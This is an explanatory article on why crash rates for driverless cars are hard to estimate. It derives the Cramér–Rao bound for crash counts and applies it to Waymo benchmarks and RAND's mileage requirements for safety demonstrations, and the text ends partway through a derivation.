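# Why crash probabilities are hard to estimate: the Cramér–Rao limit and safety claims for self-driving cars

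## What does it mean to estimate a crash probability?

Estimating a crash probability means using a record of past driving to work out how likely a vehicle is to crash in a given amount of future driving. For self-driving cars, the estimate is usually a crash rate, the expected number of crashes of a stated severity per mile driven. Serious crashes are so rare per mile that even a large fleet has few of them, so the estimate is rough. The Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem in statistics, gives a lower limit on the error for a broad class of estimates. This limit matters for the claim that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, because that claim is about crash rates.

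### Driverless and supervised cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver has to supervise it continuously (*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, 2023). Level 4 needs no supervisor. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) describes a level 4 system as fully in control of the vehicle, with no human, in the car or elsewhere, able to take over the driving. "Driverless" here means level 4 with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calls miles driven this way rider-only miles.

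When a supervised car finishes a mile without crashing, the human may have prevented a crash, so only driverless miles test the system alone. Because a driverless system does all the driving, it needs an overall crash rate, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Researchers evaluate a frontal airbag, by contrast, by looking at frontal crashes.

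Developers want that rate to decide whether to expand a service, regulators to decide whether to allow it into a city, and the public to decide whether to get in. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call the record on public roads the gold standard of evidence, and argue that agreement among researchers about it speeds adoption. All five work for Waymo and have a stake in adoption. If the cars do crash less, delay could lead to avoidable deaths, since about 108 people a day died on US roads in 2024. Sceptics need the same rate, because a fleet that crashed more than human drivers would do more harm with every mile it added.

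### Exposure and units

A crash count alone is a poor measure of how safely a fleet drives, because a fleet that doubles its driving will, on average, double its crashes even if it drives just as well. Researchers therefore divide the count by exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have occurred, which they usually measure in vehicle miles.

In the United States the exposure figure is often missing. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. It does not require them to report the miles they log, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. In December 2025 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues knew of only one company, their own employer, that had released both crash and mileage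 data for its driverless fleet. Without mileage, a researcher can still study what kinds of crashes a fleet has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for automated driving systems (ADS) from every company that files reports, but leaves their crash rates unknown.

The unit of the count also matters. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet records its own miles and its own vehicles' crashes, so the fair human comparison is crashed vehicles per mile. Nationwide in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet's vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that matched the human average look about 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers.

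Companies sometimes invert the crash rate and report miles per crash, which gives the same information but is easy to misread. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while the same increase from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by only a quarter.

### The severity ladder

To define a crash rate, we have to specify how severe a crash must be to count. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers at several levels of severity, and national statistics add fatal crashes as the most severe level.

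| Severity | What counts | Human rate | Average miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Vehicle in a crash that injures any road user | 3.77 per million miles | 265,000 |
| Airbag deployment | Vehicle in a crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 per million miles | 620,000 |
| Serious injury or worse | Vehicle in a crash where police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.21 per million miles | 4.8 million |
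| Death | Person killed, all US roads, 2025 estimate | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 91 million |

The top three rows are human benchmarks, the human crash rates that researchers compare with a self-driving fleet's. Waymo derives them from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in its service areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the injury figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, but it does not adjust the other two. The benchmarks have weaknesses, and they average over very different places, since the any-injury figure is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

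The death rate counts people killed rather than vehicles in crashes, and it covers every kind of road in the country. NHTSA includes a death if it occurs within 30 days of the crash. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles for 2023, 1.19 for 2024 and a projected 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's press release of November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths. The rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in the first half and 1.15 in each of the last two quarters. The 1.02 is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.10 for all of 2025, and the rate for the last full year is safer to use as a baseline.

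More severe crashes are much rarer. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that police recorded about 6.18 million crashes that year. About 1.68 million of them injured someone without killing anyone, and 36,297 were fatal. For each fatal crash, there were about 46 injury crashes and 170 crashes in total.

The expected number of crashes also falls with severity over the distance a driverless fleet has driven. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers at the benchmark rates would be expected to have about 1,020 injury crashes, 440 airbag crashes and 57 crashes with a serious injury or worse. At the national death rate, there would be about three deaths.

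### The true rate and the estimate

A vehicle's true crash rate is the average number of crashes per mile it would approach if it drove forever with the same software and the same mix of roads, hours and weather. Nobody can observe that rate, so researchers estimate it by dividing the crashes in a finite driving record by the miles driven.

The definition needs the phrase "the same mix" because a driver has no single true crash rate apart from a stated pattern of driving. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues computed how often passenger vehicles are involved in fatal crashes per mile in the 50 most populous US urban areas. The rate in Memphis was 7.5 times the rate in Boston. Surface streets (everything except freeways) averaged 2.3 times the freeway rate, and the rate on weekend nights was 6.2 times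 the weekday daytime rate.

Published rates for human drivers are also estimates. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, while the National Safety Council (NSC) estimated 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. Better counting can shrink such a gap, but even a perfect count partly reflects chance. NHTSA does not test changes in fatal crashes for statistical significance because it counts every fatal crash. That is reasonable if the goal is to know how many there were. But for estimating how dangerous the driving was, the 36,297 fatal crashes of 2024 are one of many possible outcomes. With the same drivers, roads and underlying risk, there could easily have been a couple of hundred more or fewer.

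### From one second to many million miles

To work out how far off an estimate could be by chance, we need a model of how crashes occur. We can divide the driving into $N$ short steps of, say, one second. In each step the vehicle either crashes or does not. The Bernoulli model represents this outcome with a variable that equals 1 (a crash) with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$. The variable's mean is $p$, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is $p(1-p)$.

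At an assumed city average of 18 miles an hour, a car covers 0.005 miles in a one-second step. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the per-step crash probability $p$ is then about one in a billion. The step length is arbitrary, since half-second steps would halve $p$ and double $N$, leaving the product $Np$ unchanged. This product is the expected crash count, usually written $\lambda$, and equals the crash rate times the miles driven.

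Now add up the steps. If every step has the same $p$ and no step influences another, the total number of crashes $K$ follows the binomial distribution. With $p$ written as $\lambda/N$, the probability of exactly $k$ crashes is

$$P(K=k)=\frac{N(N-1)\cdots(N-k+1)}{N^k}\cdot\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\cdot\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{N}\right)^{N-k}$$

Let $N$ grow while $\lambda$ stays fixed, which forces $p$ towards zero. The first fraction approaches 1, because $k$ is negligible beside $N$. The last factor approaches $e^{-\lambda}$. What remains is the Poisson distribution:

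$$P(K=k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Its mean and variance both equal $\lambda$. The approximation is very accurate for crash data. Le Cam's inequality shows that the two models' probabilities for any outcome differ by at most $\lambda p$, which is a few billionths when $\lambda$ is around 2. A version of the inequality also covers steps with unequal probabilities, since a left turn across traffic is more dangerous than a wait at a red light. In that case, $\lambda$ is the sum of the steps' probabilities.

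The main concern with the Poisson model is its assumption that crashes are independent. If a software fault keeps causing the same crash at the same junction until someone fixes it, crashes cluster and their count varies more than the model allows. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists the Poisson model among the standard tools for crash counts, along with related models such as the negative binomial, which allows for this extra variation. Waymo uses the Poisson model for its own crash rates.

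Suppose human drivers cover 10 million miles at the benchmark rate for serious-injury crashes, so that $\lambda$ is 2.1. Under the model, the chance of no such crashes is 12%, of one 26%, of two 27%, of three 19%, and of four or more 16%. An analyst who saw no crashes would estimate a rate of zero, while one who saw four would estimate 0.4 per million miles, nearly double the true rate, even though the drivers were equally safe in both cases.

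### Measuring the error of an estimate

Waymo explains the statistics of such comparisons using a school exam as an example. In a large district, 30% of students fail. Someone who does not know this rate estimates it from the share of students who failed in one class of 20, picked at random.

The share in any one class may be off, but over many such classes the shares average out to 30%. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. Crashes divided by miles is an unbiased estimator of the crash rate. An unbiased estimator is not necessarily accurate, though. A rule that always answered "25%" would be biased, yet it would be closer to the true 30% than the shares from many classes of 20.

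The Bernoulli formula also gives the spread of the estimates. For a class of 20, the variance of the share is 0.3 × 0.7 / 20, or 0.0105. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.10, so the estimate from a typical class is off by around ten percentage points. Dividing the standard deviation by the true value of 0.3 gives the relative standard error, here 34%. The relative error is more useful for crashes, because an error of one crash per million miles is trivial for fender-benders but enormous for fatal crashes.

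If 10 of the 20 students fail, a 95% confidence interval for the class's underlying failure rate runs from 27% to 73%. Intervals computed this way cover the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The district's 30% rate lies inside the interval, so the class may be an ordinary one that had bad luck, even though its failure rate looks far worse. If only one student fails, the interval runs from about 0% to 25%, which excludes 30%, so luck is a poor explanation. Waymo reaches the same two conclusions with Poisson intervals.

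Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Suppose a class is taught so badly that its true failure rate is 50%. With 20 students, a standard test against the district's 30% will detect the difference only 41% of the time. With 100 students, it will do so 98% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from the small class is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

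Enlarging the comparison group barely reduces the uncertainty. Comparing the class of 20 with a state's 100,000 students instead of the district's 1,000 gives almost the same interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the class. Likewise, when a driverless fleet is compared with the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year, most of the statistical uncertainty comes from the fleet's few crashes.

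## How precise can an estimate from crash counts be?

The obvious way to estimate a crash rate is to divide crashes by miles. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate made from crash/no-crash data can have a relative standard error below about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected crash count. Division already reaches this limit, so no other unbiased formula can get a more precise rate from the same miles, even if it uses information that division ignores, such as when each crash happened and how far the cars drove between crashes.

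The Indian statistician Calyampudi Radhakrishna Rao published the bound in 1945, in a paper on how accurate an estimate can be (Nielsen, 2013, *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry*). He had taken a statistics course in Calcutta as a last resort after missing the deadline for a mathematics scholarship (Prakasa Rao, Carter and colleagues, 2020, *C. R. Rao*). Harald Cramér gave the same result in a 1946 textbook. But Maurice Fréchet had already found it in 1943, and Georges Darmois extended it in 1945, according to *Lower bounds on mean squared errors* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes.

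### How much we learn from one step of driving

We keep the Bernoulli model from the previous section, with $N$ independent steps, and write $y$ for the outcome of one step. One formula covers both a crash ($y=1$) and no crash ($y=0$):

$$P(y;p)=p^{y}(1-p)^{1-y}$$

Usually we read this as the probability of $y$ for a known $p$. After the step is over we know $y$ and want $p$, so we read it the other way, as a function of $p$. Statisticians call that function the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to work with, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

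$$\ell(p)=y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is the score:

$$s=\frac{y}{p}-\frac{1-y}{1-p}=\frac{y-p}{p(1-p)}$$

A positive score means a slightly higher $p$ would fit the outcome better, and a negative score means a slightly lower one would. If $p$ is one in 32 million, roughly the probability of an injury crash in one second of human driving, a second with a crash has a score of about +32 million and a second without one has a score of about −1. Crash-free seconds are about 32 million times as common, so the scores average to zero at the true $p$.

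The Fisher information is the variance of the score. The variance of $y$ is $p(1-p)$, and the score is $y-p$ divided by $p(1-p)$, so

$$I(p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

It may not be obvious why this deserves the name "information". Nielsen gives a geometric reason: the same quantity measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. If the curve is nearly flat, many values of $p$ fit the data about equally well. If it has a sharp peak, only a narrow range does. We can check that the two definitions agree by differentiating the score once more, which gives $-y/p^2-(1-y)/(1-p)^2$. Its average, with the sign flipped, is

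$$\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The term $1/p$ comes from the crash outcome and the term $1/(1-p)$ from the crash-free one. In the example they are 32 million and 1, so nearly all the information comes from the rare steps with a crash. Most driving data contain little information about the events that matter most, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) named the curse of rarity in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. We still need the crash-free steps because they make up the exposure.

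Information adds up over independent steps. The probability of a whole record is the product of the steps' probabilities, so its log-likelihood is a sum, and so is its score. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. For $N$ steps the total information is therefore

$$I_N=\frac{N}{p(1-p)}$$

### Proving the bound

Let $x$ be a complete record of $N$ steps, $P(x;p)$ its probability, and $S$ its total score. Let $T$ be any unbiased estimator of $p$.

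The probabilities of all possible records add up to 1 whatever $p$ is. A sum that never changes has a slope of zero, so the derivatives of the probabilities add up to zero. The score is the derivative of $\ln P$, which means that the derivative of $P$ is $S$ times $P$. Hence

$$\sum_x S(x)\,P(x;p)=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad E[S]=0$$

Next we use the fact that $T$ is unbiased. Its average equals $p$ for every possible $p$:

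$$\sum_x T(x)\,P(x;p)=p$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $p$. The right side becomes 1. On the left, $T(x)$ depends only on the record, so the derivative acts only on the probabilities:

$$\sum_x T(x)\,S(x)\,P(x;p)=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad E[TS]=1$$

Because $E[S]$ is zero, we can subtract $p$ from $T$ without changing this average, so $E[(T-p)S]=1$, which is the key step in the proof. When the true $p$ goes up, the average of an unbiased estimator must go up by the same amount. This can happen only if the estimator varies with the score, so its variance can't fall below a certain amount.

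The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality tells us how much. For any two random quantities $U$ and $V$,

$$(E[UV])^2\le E[U^2]\;E[V^2]$$

To see why, note that $(U-cV)^2$ is never negative, whatever number we choose for $c$, so its average is not negative either. Choosing $c=E[UV]/E[V^2]$ and multiplying out the square gives the inequality. Now set $U=T-p$ and $V=S$. The left side is 1, $E[U^2]$ is the variance of $T$, and $E[V^2]$ is the total information $I_N$. So $1\le \mathrm{Var}(T)\cdot I_N$, which we can rearrange as

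$$\mathrm{Var}(T)\ge\frac{1}{I_N}=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error (RSE):

$$\mathrm{RSE}\ge\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Li and colleagues give the same formulas in Appendix A of *Simulating the Unseen*, where they cite the bound as a known theorem and apply it to crashes.

In the proof, we differentiated a sum term by term, which can fail for infinite sums and integrals. According to *Lower bounds on mean squared errors*, Rao's paper did not state conditions strong enough to justify this, but Cramér did so for a special case. Differentiating term by term is valid for crash records because $N$ yes/no steps have only finitely many possible outcomes. We only have to assume that $p$ is neither 0 nor 1.

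The bound does not apply to some other estimation problems. Suppose we draw numbers evenly from the range between 0 and an unknown maximum, and estimate the maximum by the largest number drawn. Vos (2026) mentions in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. The unknown maximum determines which numbers are possible, so each draw rules out every maximum smaller than itself. Crash data can't rule out any $p$ between 0 and 1 in this way, because every record is possible under every such $p$.

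### Plain division cannot be improved

The number of crashes $K$ is a sum of $N$ independent outcomes, each with variance $p(1-p)$. The variance of the crash frequency $K/N$ is therefore $p(1-p)/N$, which equals the bound. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) makes the same observation about yes/no samples in general. The equality holds for every $N$, so the variance of 0.0105 for the class of 20 students in the previous section was already the smallest possible.

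The proof also shows that no other unbiased estimator is as precise as $K/N$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality becomes an equality only if $U$ is a fixed multiple of $V$, which here means $T-p=S/I_N$. The total score $S$ is $(K-Np)/(p(1-p))$, and dividing it by $I_N$ gives $K/N-p$, so $T$ must be $K/N$.

An analyst who discarded every second step would still have an unbiased estimate, but with twice the variance. Using the exact times of the crashes would not improve the estimate, because if $p$ is constant, all arrangements of the same number of crashes are equally likely. Unbiased estimates from a neural network that receives only the column of zeros and ones can be no more precise than the number of crashes divided by the number of steps.

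Crash counts have an unbiased estimator that reaches the bound, but some problems have none. For the variance $\sigma^2$ of a bell curve with unknown mean, *Lower bounds on mean squared errors* gives a bound of $2\sigma^4/n$, while the best unbiased estimator has a variance of $2\sigma^4/(n-1)$.

### Only the expected crash count matters

The formula depends on the miles and the crash rate only through their product, the expected crash count. The Poisson model gives the same result without dividing the driving into steps. Nielsen shows that the information in a Poisson count about its mean $\lambda$ is $1/\lambda$. The smallest possible variance is then $\lambda$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

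| Expected crashes | Standard deviation of the count | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |

Halving the error takes four times as many expected crashes, and so four times as many miles at the same crash rate. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many of both.

With 100 expected crashes, the standard error is 10% of the true rate, and about 95% of records give an estimate within two standard errors, or 20%, of the true rate. When very few crashes are expected, the standard error describes the likely estimates poorly. With one expected crash, it is 100% of the true rate. There is a 37% chance of seeing no crashes and estimating a rate of zero, a 37% chance of seeing one and estimating the rate exactly, and a 26% chance of seeing more and estimating at least twice the true rate.

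The same rule makes a safer fleet's crash rate harder to estimate precisely. If a fleet halves its crash rate, it has half as many crashes over the same distance, and the relative error of its estimated rate grows by a factor of 1.4. But it is not necessarily harder to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet would average four crashes over a distance in which human drivers would average 25. The relative error of its estimated rate is 50%, but the chance of it having 12 or more crashes, about half the human average, is less than one in a thousand.

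### The length of the step makes no difference

Suppose drivers have injury crashes at Waymo's human benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles and average 30 miles an hour. To estimate that crash rate with a relative error of 10%, we need 100 expected crashes, however finely we divide the driving.

| Step length | Distance per step | Crash probability per step | Steps needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
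| 0.1 seconds | 0.00083 miles | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 32 billion | 26.5 million |
| 1 second | 0.0083 miles | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 billion | 26.5 million |
| 1 minute | 0.5 miles | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 53 million | 26.5 million |

A single car would have to drive nonstop for about 101 years to cover that distance. The assumed speed does not affect the mileage either. At 18 miles an hour, $p$ for a one-second step falls to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ and the car takes 168 years, but the required distance is still 26.5 million miles.

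Logging a car's state ten times a second instead of once produces ten times as many rows of data, but no more evidence about its crash rate. To judge how precise an estimate from billions of rows can be, we need to know how many crashes to expect in them.

If a step is so long that two crashes could easily happen in it, however, a yes/no record loses information because it doesn't distinguish one crash from two. With $m$ expected crashes per step, the record keeps a fraction $m/(e^m-1)$ of the information in the full count. For a step of 265,000 miles, $m$ is about 1 at the benchmark rate, so the record keeps only 58%. For a one-minute step, the loss is about one part in a million.

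### Why high information can mean low precision

The formula $I(p)=1/(p(1-p))$ can be confusing because it seems to imply that rare events are the easiest to estimate. *Bayesian estimation for collisional thermometry and time-optimal holonomic quantum computation* (2023) points out that this information is smallest at $p=1/2$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. It is 4 for a fair coin and about 32 million for a one-second step of driving at the benchmark rate, which makes a second of driving look eight million times as informative as a coin toss.

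An estimate of a crash probability has a smaller absolute error than an estimate from the same number of coin tosses, but a much larger relative error. After a million tosses, the standard error of the estimated probability of heads is 0.0005, a thousandth of the probability itself. After a million seconds of driving, the standard error of the estimated crash probability per second is only 0.00000018, but the probability itself is about 0.00000003, so the error is more than five times as large as the probability.

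To measure relative precision directly, we can ask about $\ln p$ instead of $p$, since a small change in $\ln p$ is a proportional change in $p$. *A Pessimistic Approximation for the Fisher Information Measure* (2015) gives the general formula. If the probability $\nu$ of a "yes" depends on some parameter $\theta$, the information about $\theta$ is

$$\frac{1}{\nu(1-\nu)}\left(\frac{d\nu}{d\theta}\right)^2$$

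Set $\theta=\ln p$. Then $\nu=e^\theta=p$, its derivative is also $p$, and the information about $\ln p$ is

$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the relative scale, the information from one step is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 for a coin toss and about 0.00000003 for a second of driving. We therefore learn about 32 million times as much from the coin toss. Over $N$ steps the information is $Np/(1-p)$, and one over its square root equals the relative standard error we derived above.

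The same distinction explains the result about step length. Shortening the steps from one second to a tenth of a second gives ten times as many steps, each with ten times the information about its own $p$, so the total information about $p$ rises a hundredfold. But the new $p$ is ten times smaller, so keeping the same relative error takes a hundred times as much information. The total information about $\ln p$ therefore does not change.

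Vos stresses that the variance of an estimate depends on the scale we choose for the unknown quantity, and that on some scales the variance does not exist. Miles per crash is one of those scales. A record without a crash gives an infinite estimate, and every record has some chance, however small, of containing no crash. The estimate therefore has an infinite average over repeated samples and no standard error. This is another reason to work with crashes per mile.

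### Are huge datasets always noisy?

After deriving the bound, Li and colleagues conclude that for very small crash probabilities "even extremely large datasets yield noisy estimates". They put the crash probability per time step, $p$, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. In a billion steps, we expect one crash at the lower end of that range, which gives a relative error of 100%, and 1,000 crashes at the upper end, which gives an error of 3%. Their conclusion therefore holds only when the number of steps is not much larger than $1/p$.

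National crash statistics show that the probability of a very rare event can be estimated precisely. At 30 miles an hour, the chance of a fatal crash in one second of driving is around 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the lowest probability that Li and colleagues consider. Yet the 36,297 fatal crashes on US roads in 2024 give a relative standard error of 0.5%. Chance has little effect on the annual rate because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. The introduction to Li and colleagues' paper gives 40,901 as the number of fatal crashes in 2023. That appears to be the number of deaths, because it matches the paper's rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles over the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove. Either figure gives an error of about half a percent.

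The remark is a much fairer description of the data the paper is mainly about, detailed recordings of individual cars. The largest study of human driving in its tables is SHRP 2, for which researchers fitted instruments to the cars of about 3,100 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. The cars covered 33 million miles, or about four billion seconds at 30 miles an hour. Li and colleagues put the number of crashes at between 1,000 and 2,000, most of them minor. That is enough to estimate the overall crash rate with a relative error of 2% or 3%. At the 2023 national death rate, however, we would expect only 0.4 deaths over the same distance, which means a relative error of about 155%, so the data are nearly useless for estimating the rate of fatal crashes.

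The paper also calls learning from crashes alone "statistically inefficient". This is true in the everyday sense, since it takes a great deal of driving to observe each crash. But it is technically wrong for estimating a crash rate, because the crash frequency reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, which is what makes an estimator efficient. The paper proposes adding near-misses, which means collecting different data.

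Liu and Feng write that the amount of data needed often grows "dramatically" with rarity. For crash rates, it grows in proportion to rarity, so an event ten times as rare takes ten times as many miles to estimate with the same relative error. This is much slower than the exponential growth they describe for problems with many dimensions.

They also prove a theorem about training a neural network to drive. Ordinary scenes can add random noise to each training update without improving safety. Under their assumptions, using only the safety-critical scenes reduces the variance at least in proportion to how rare those scenes are. If one scene in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. This method does not make an estimate from crash counts more precise. A step without a crash adds exactly zero to the count, so leaving it out removes no noise.

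### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies only to unbiased estimators, and a biased one can easily have a lower variance. For example, an estimator that always gives zero has no variance. Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, allows a fairer comparison with the crash frequency. The zero estimator is always off by exactly $p$, so its relative error is 100% however much data we have. The crash frequency has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is worse than 100% whenever we expect less than one crash. By this measure, always estimating zero would be more accurate than counting the deaths in SHRP 2. Nobody should accept that as a safety argument, but it shows how little we can learn from data in which we expect less than one crash.

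A less extreme approach is to multiply the crash frequency by some number below 1. The best multiplier is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which reduces the relative error to $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$. With four expected crashes, the error is 45% instead of 50%, and with 100 it is 9.95% instead of 10%. This small gain can't be achieved in practice, because choosing the best multiplier requires knowing $\lambda$, the quantity we are trying to estimate.

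In 1951 the statistician Joseph Hodges found a rule for estimating an average that seems to do better than the ordinary average. It shrinks the estimate towards zero only when the data lie close to zero. If the true value is exactly zero, the rule is more accurate than the ordinary average. Vos analyses a version that halves the estimate in such cases. For true values a little way from zero, its mean squared error rises to 2.5 times that of the ordinary average with 100 observations, and to 6 times with 1,000. Larger gains over a range of plausible crash rates have to come from information outside the record, such as prior evidence about how safe the system is.

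The formula also assumes that crashes are independent. Suppose that every software fault causes four crashes before engineers fix it. Those four crashes provide no more information about the crash rate than one independent crash would. A record with 100 expected crashes then contains 25 expected faults. The number of faults has a standard deviation of 5, so the number of crashes has a standard deviation of 20, and the relative error is 20%, twice the 10% that the formula gives.

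Changes in risk from one moment to the next are less of a problem. Li and colleagues let the crash probability differ from step to step and estimate its average. As long as the steps are independent, the count varies no more than it would if every step had the average probability. But the estimate is only an average over the driving that took place. If 100 crashes are spread evenly over four versions of the software, we can estimate the average rate of the four versions to within about 10%. The newest version has only 25 crashes, so its own rate is uncertain by about 20%. To use all 100 crashes for the newest version, we have to assume that the updates did not change the crash rate.

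The formula is also hard to apply directly because it contains the true $p$, which analysts do not know. They usually substitute the estimate, which gives a relative error of $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ observed crashes. This works well for large counts but fails when there are no crashes. The estimated rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, which would wrongly imply that the cars could never crash. As Vos describes, the score of a record without crashes is $-N/(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the likelihood keeps rising as $p$ falls toward zero and has no peak in between. A record without crashes still lets us put an upper limit on the crash rate, using a different calculation given in the next section.

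The bound we derived is for yes/no data from ordinary driving. Cars also record speeds, distances and hard braking, and engineers can simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Each kind of data has its own Fisher information and its own bound, which may well be lower. But we still want to estimate the rate of real crashes, so any gain depends on knowing how the new data relate to those crashes. If we count hard braking, for example, we need to know how often it ends in a crash. If we get that number wrong, collecting more hard-braking data will not correct the estimate.

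## How many miles would a safety demonstration need?

The distance depends on the claim. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion. For injuries instead of deaths, each distance is about 70 times shorter.

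These figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American policy research institute. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, which gives a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time of the report, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. At the human rate, we would expect 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths in Google's record was very weak evidence of safety.

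Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by imagining 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles an hour. Such a fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year. No developer they knew of had that many cars.

### A record without a death

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles and nobody dies. If its true death rate is $r$ per mile, the Poisson model puts the chance of such a record at $e^{-rn}$. A high rate makes the record unlikely, so we can reject every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate we can't reject satisfies

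$$e^{-rn}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}=\frac{2.996}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$. If $r$ is 1.09 per 100 million miles, $n$ is 275 million, which RAND's imaginary fleet would take 12.5 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock use the binomial version of the formula, which gives the same answer.

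The car industry uses the same calculation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, find it in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is that the car brakes for no reason. The benchmark is how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. These are far more common than deaths, so the required distance is much shorter.

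The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% the distance rises to 422 million miles, and at 50% it falls to 64 million. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50% for vehicle components. That would be a weak standard for a whole driving system, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and a fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. We would expect three deaths over that distance at the human rate. We would expect 1.5 from a fleet with half that rate, and its chance of having none is 22%. The chance rises to 55% if the fleet's death rate is 80% below the human rate, and to 74% if it is 90% below.

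### Measuring the death rate

Kalra and Paddock's second question is how far a fleet has to drive before we know its death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{x}$ for $x$ deaths, the smallest value the Cramér–Rao bound allows, so we need

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{x}}=0.2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 96$$

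If the fleet's true death rate equals the human one, the 100 cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, before 96 deaths occurred. A record has to be this large before we can trust the first digit of its death rate, though nobody would let a test run until 96 people had died just to measure a rate.

### Showing an improvement

The third question is how many miles would show that a fleet is safer than human drivers. Write $H$ for the human rate and $\lambda$ for the fleet's true rate, here a rate per mile. Over $n$ miles the standard error of the fleet's estimated rate is $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. Kalra and Paddock count the fleet as significantly safer if its estimated rate is at least 1.645 standard errors below $H$, which corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring it safer. A typical record just reaches that threshold when

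$$H-\lambda=1.645\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{n}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

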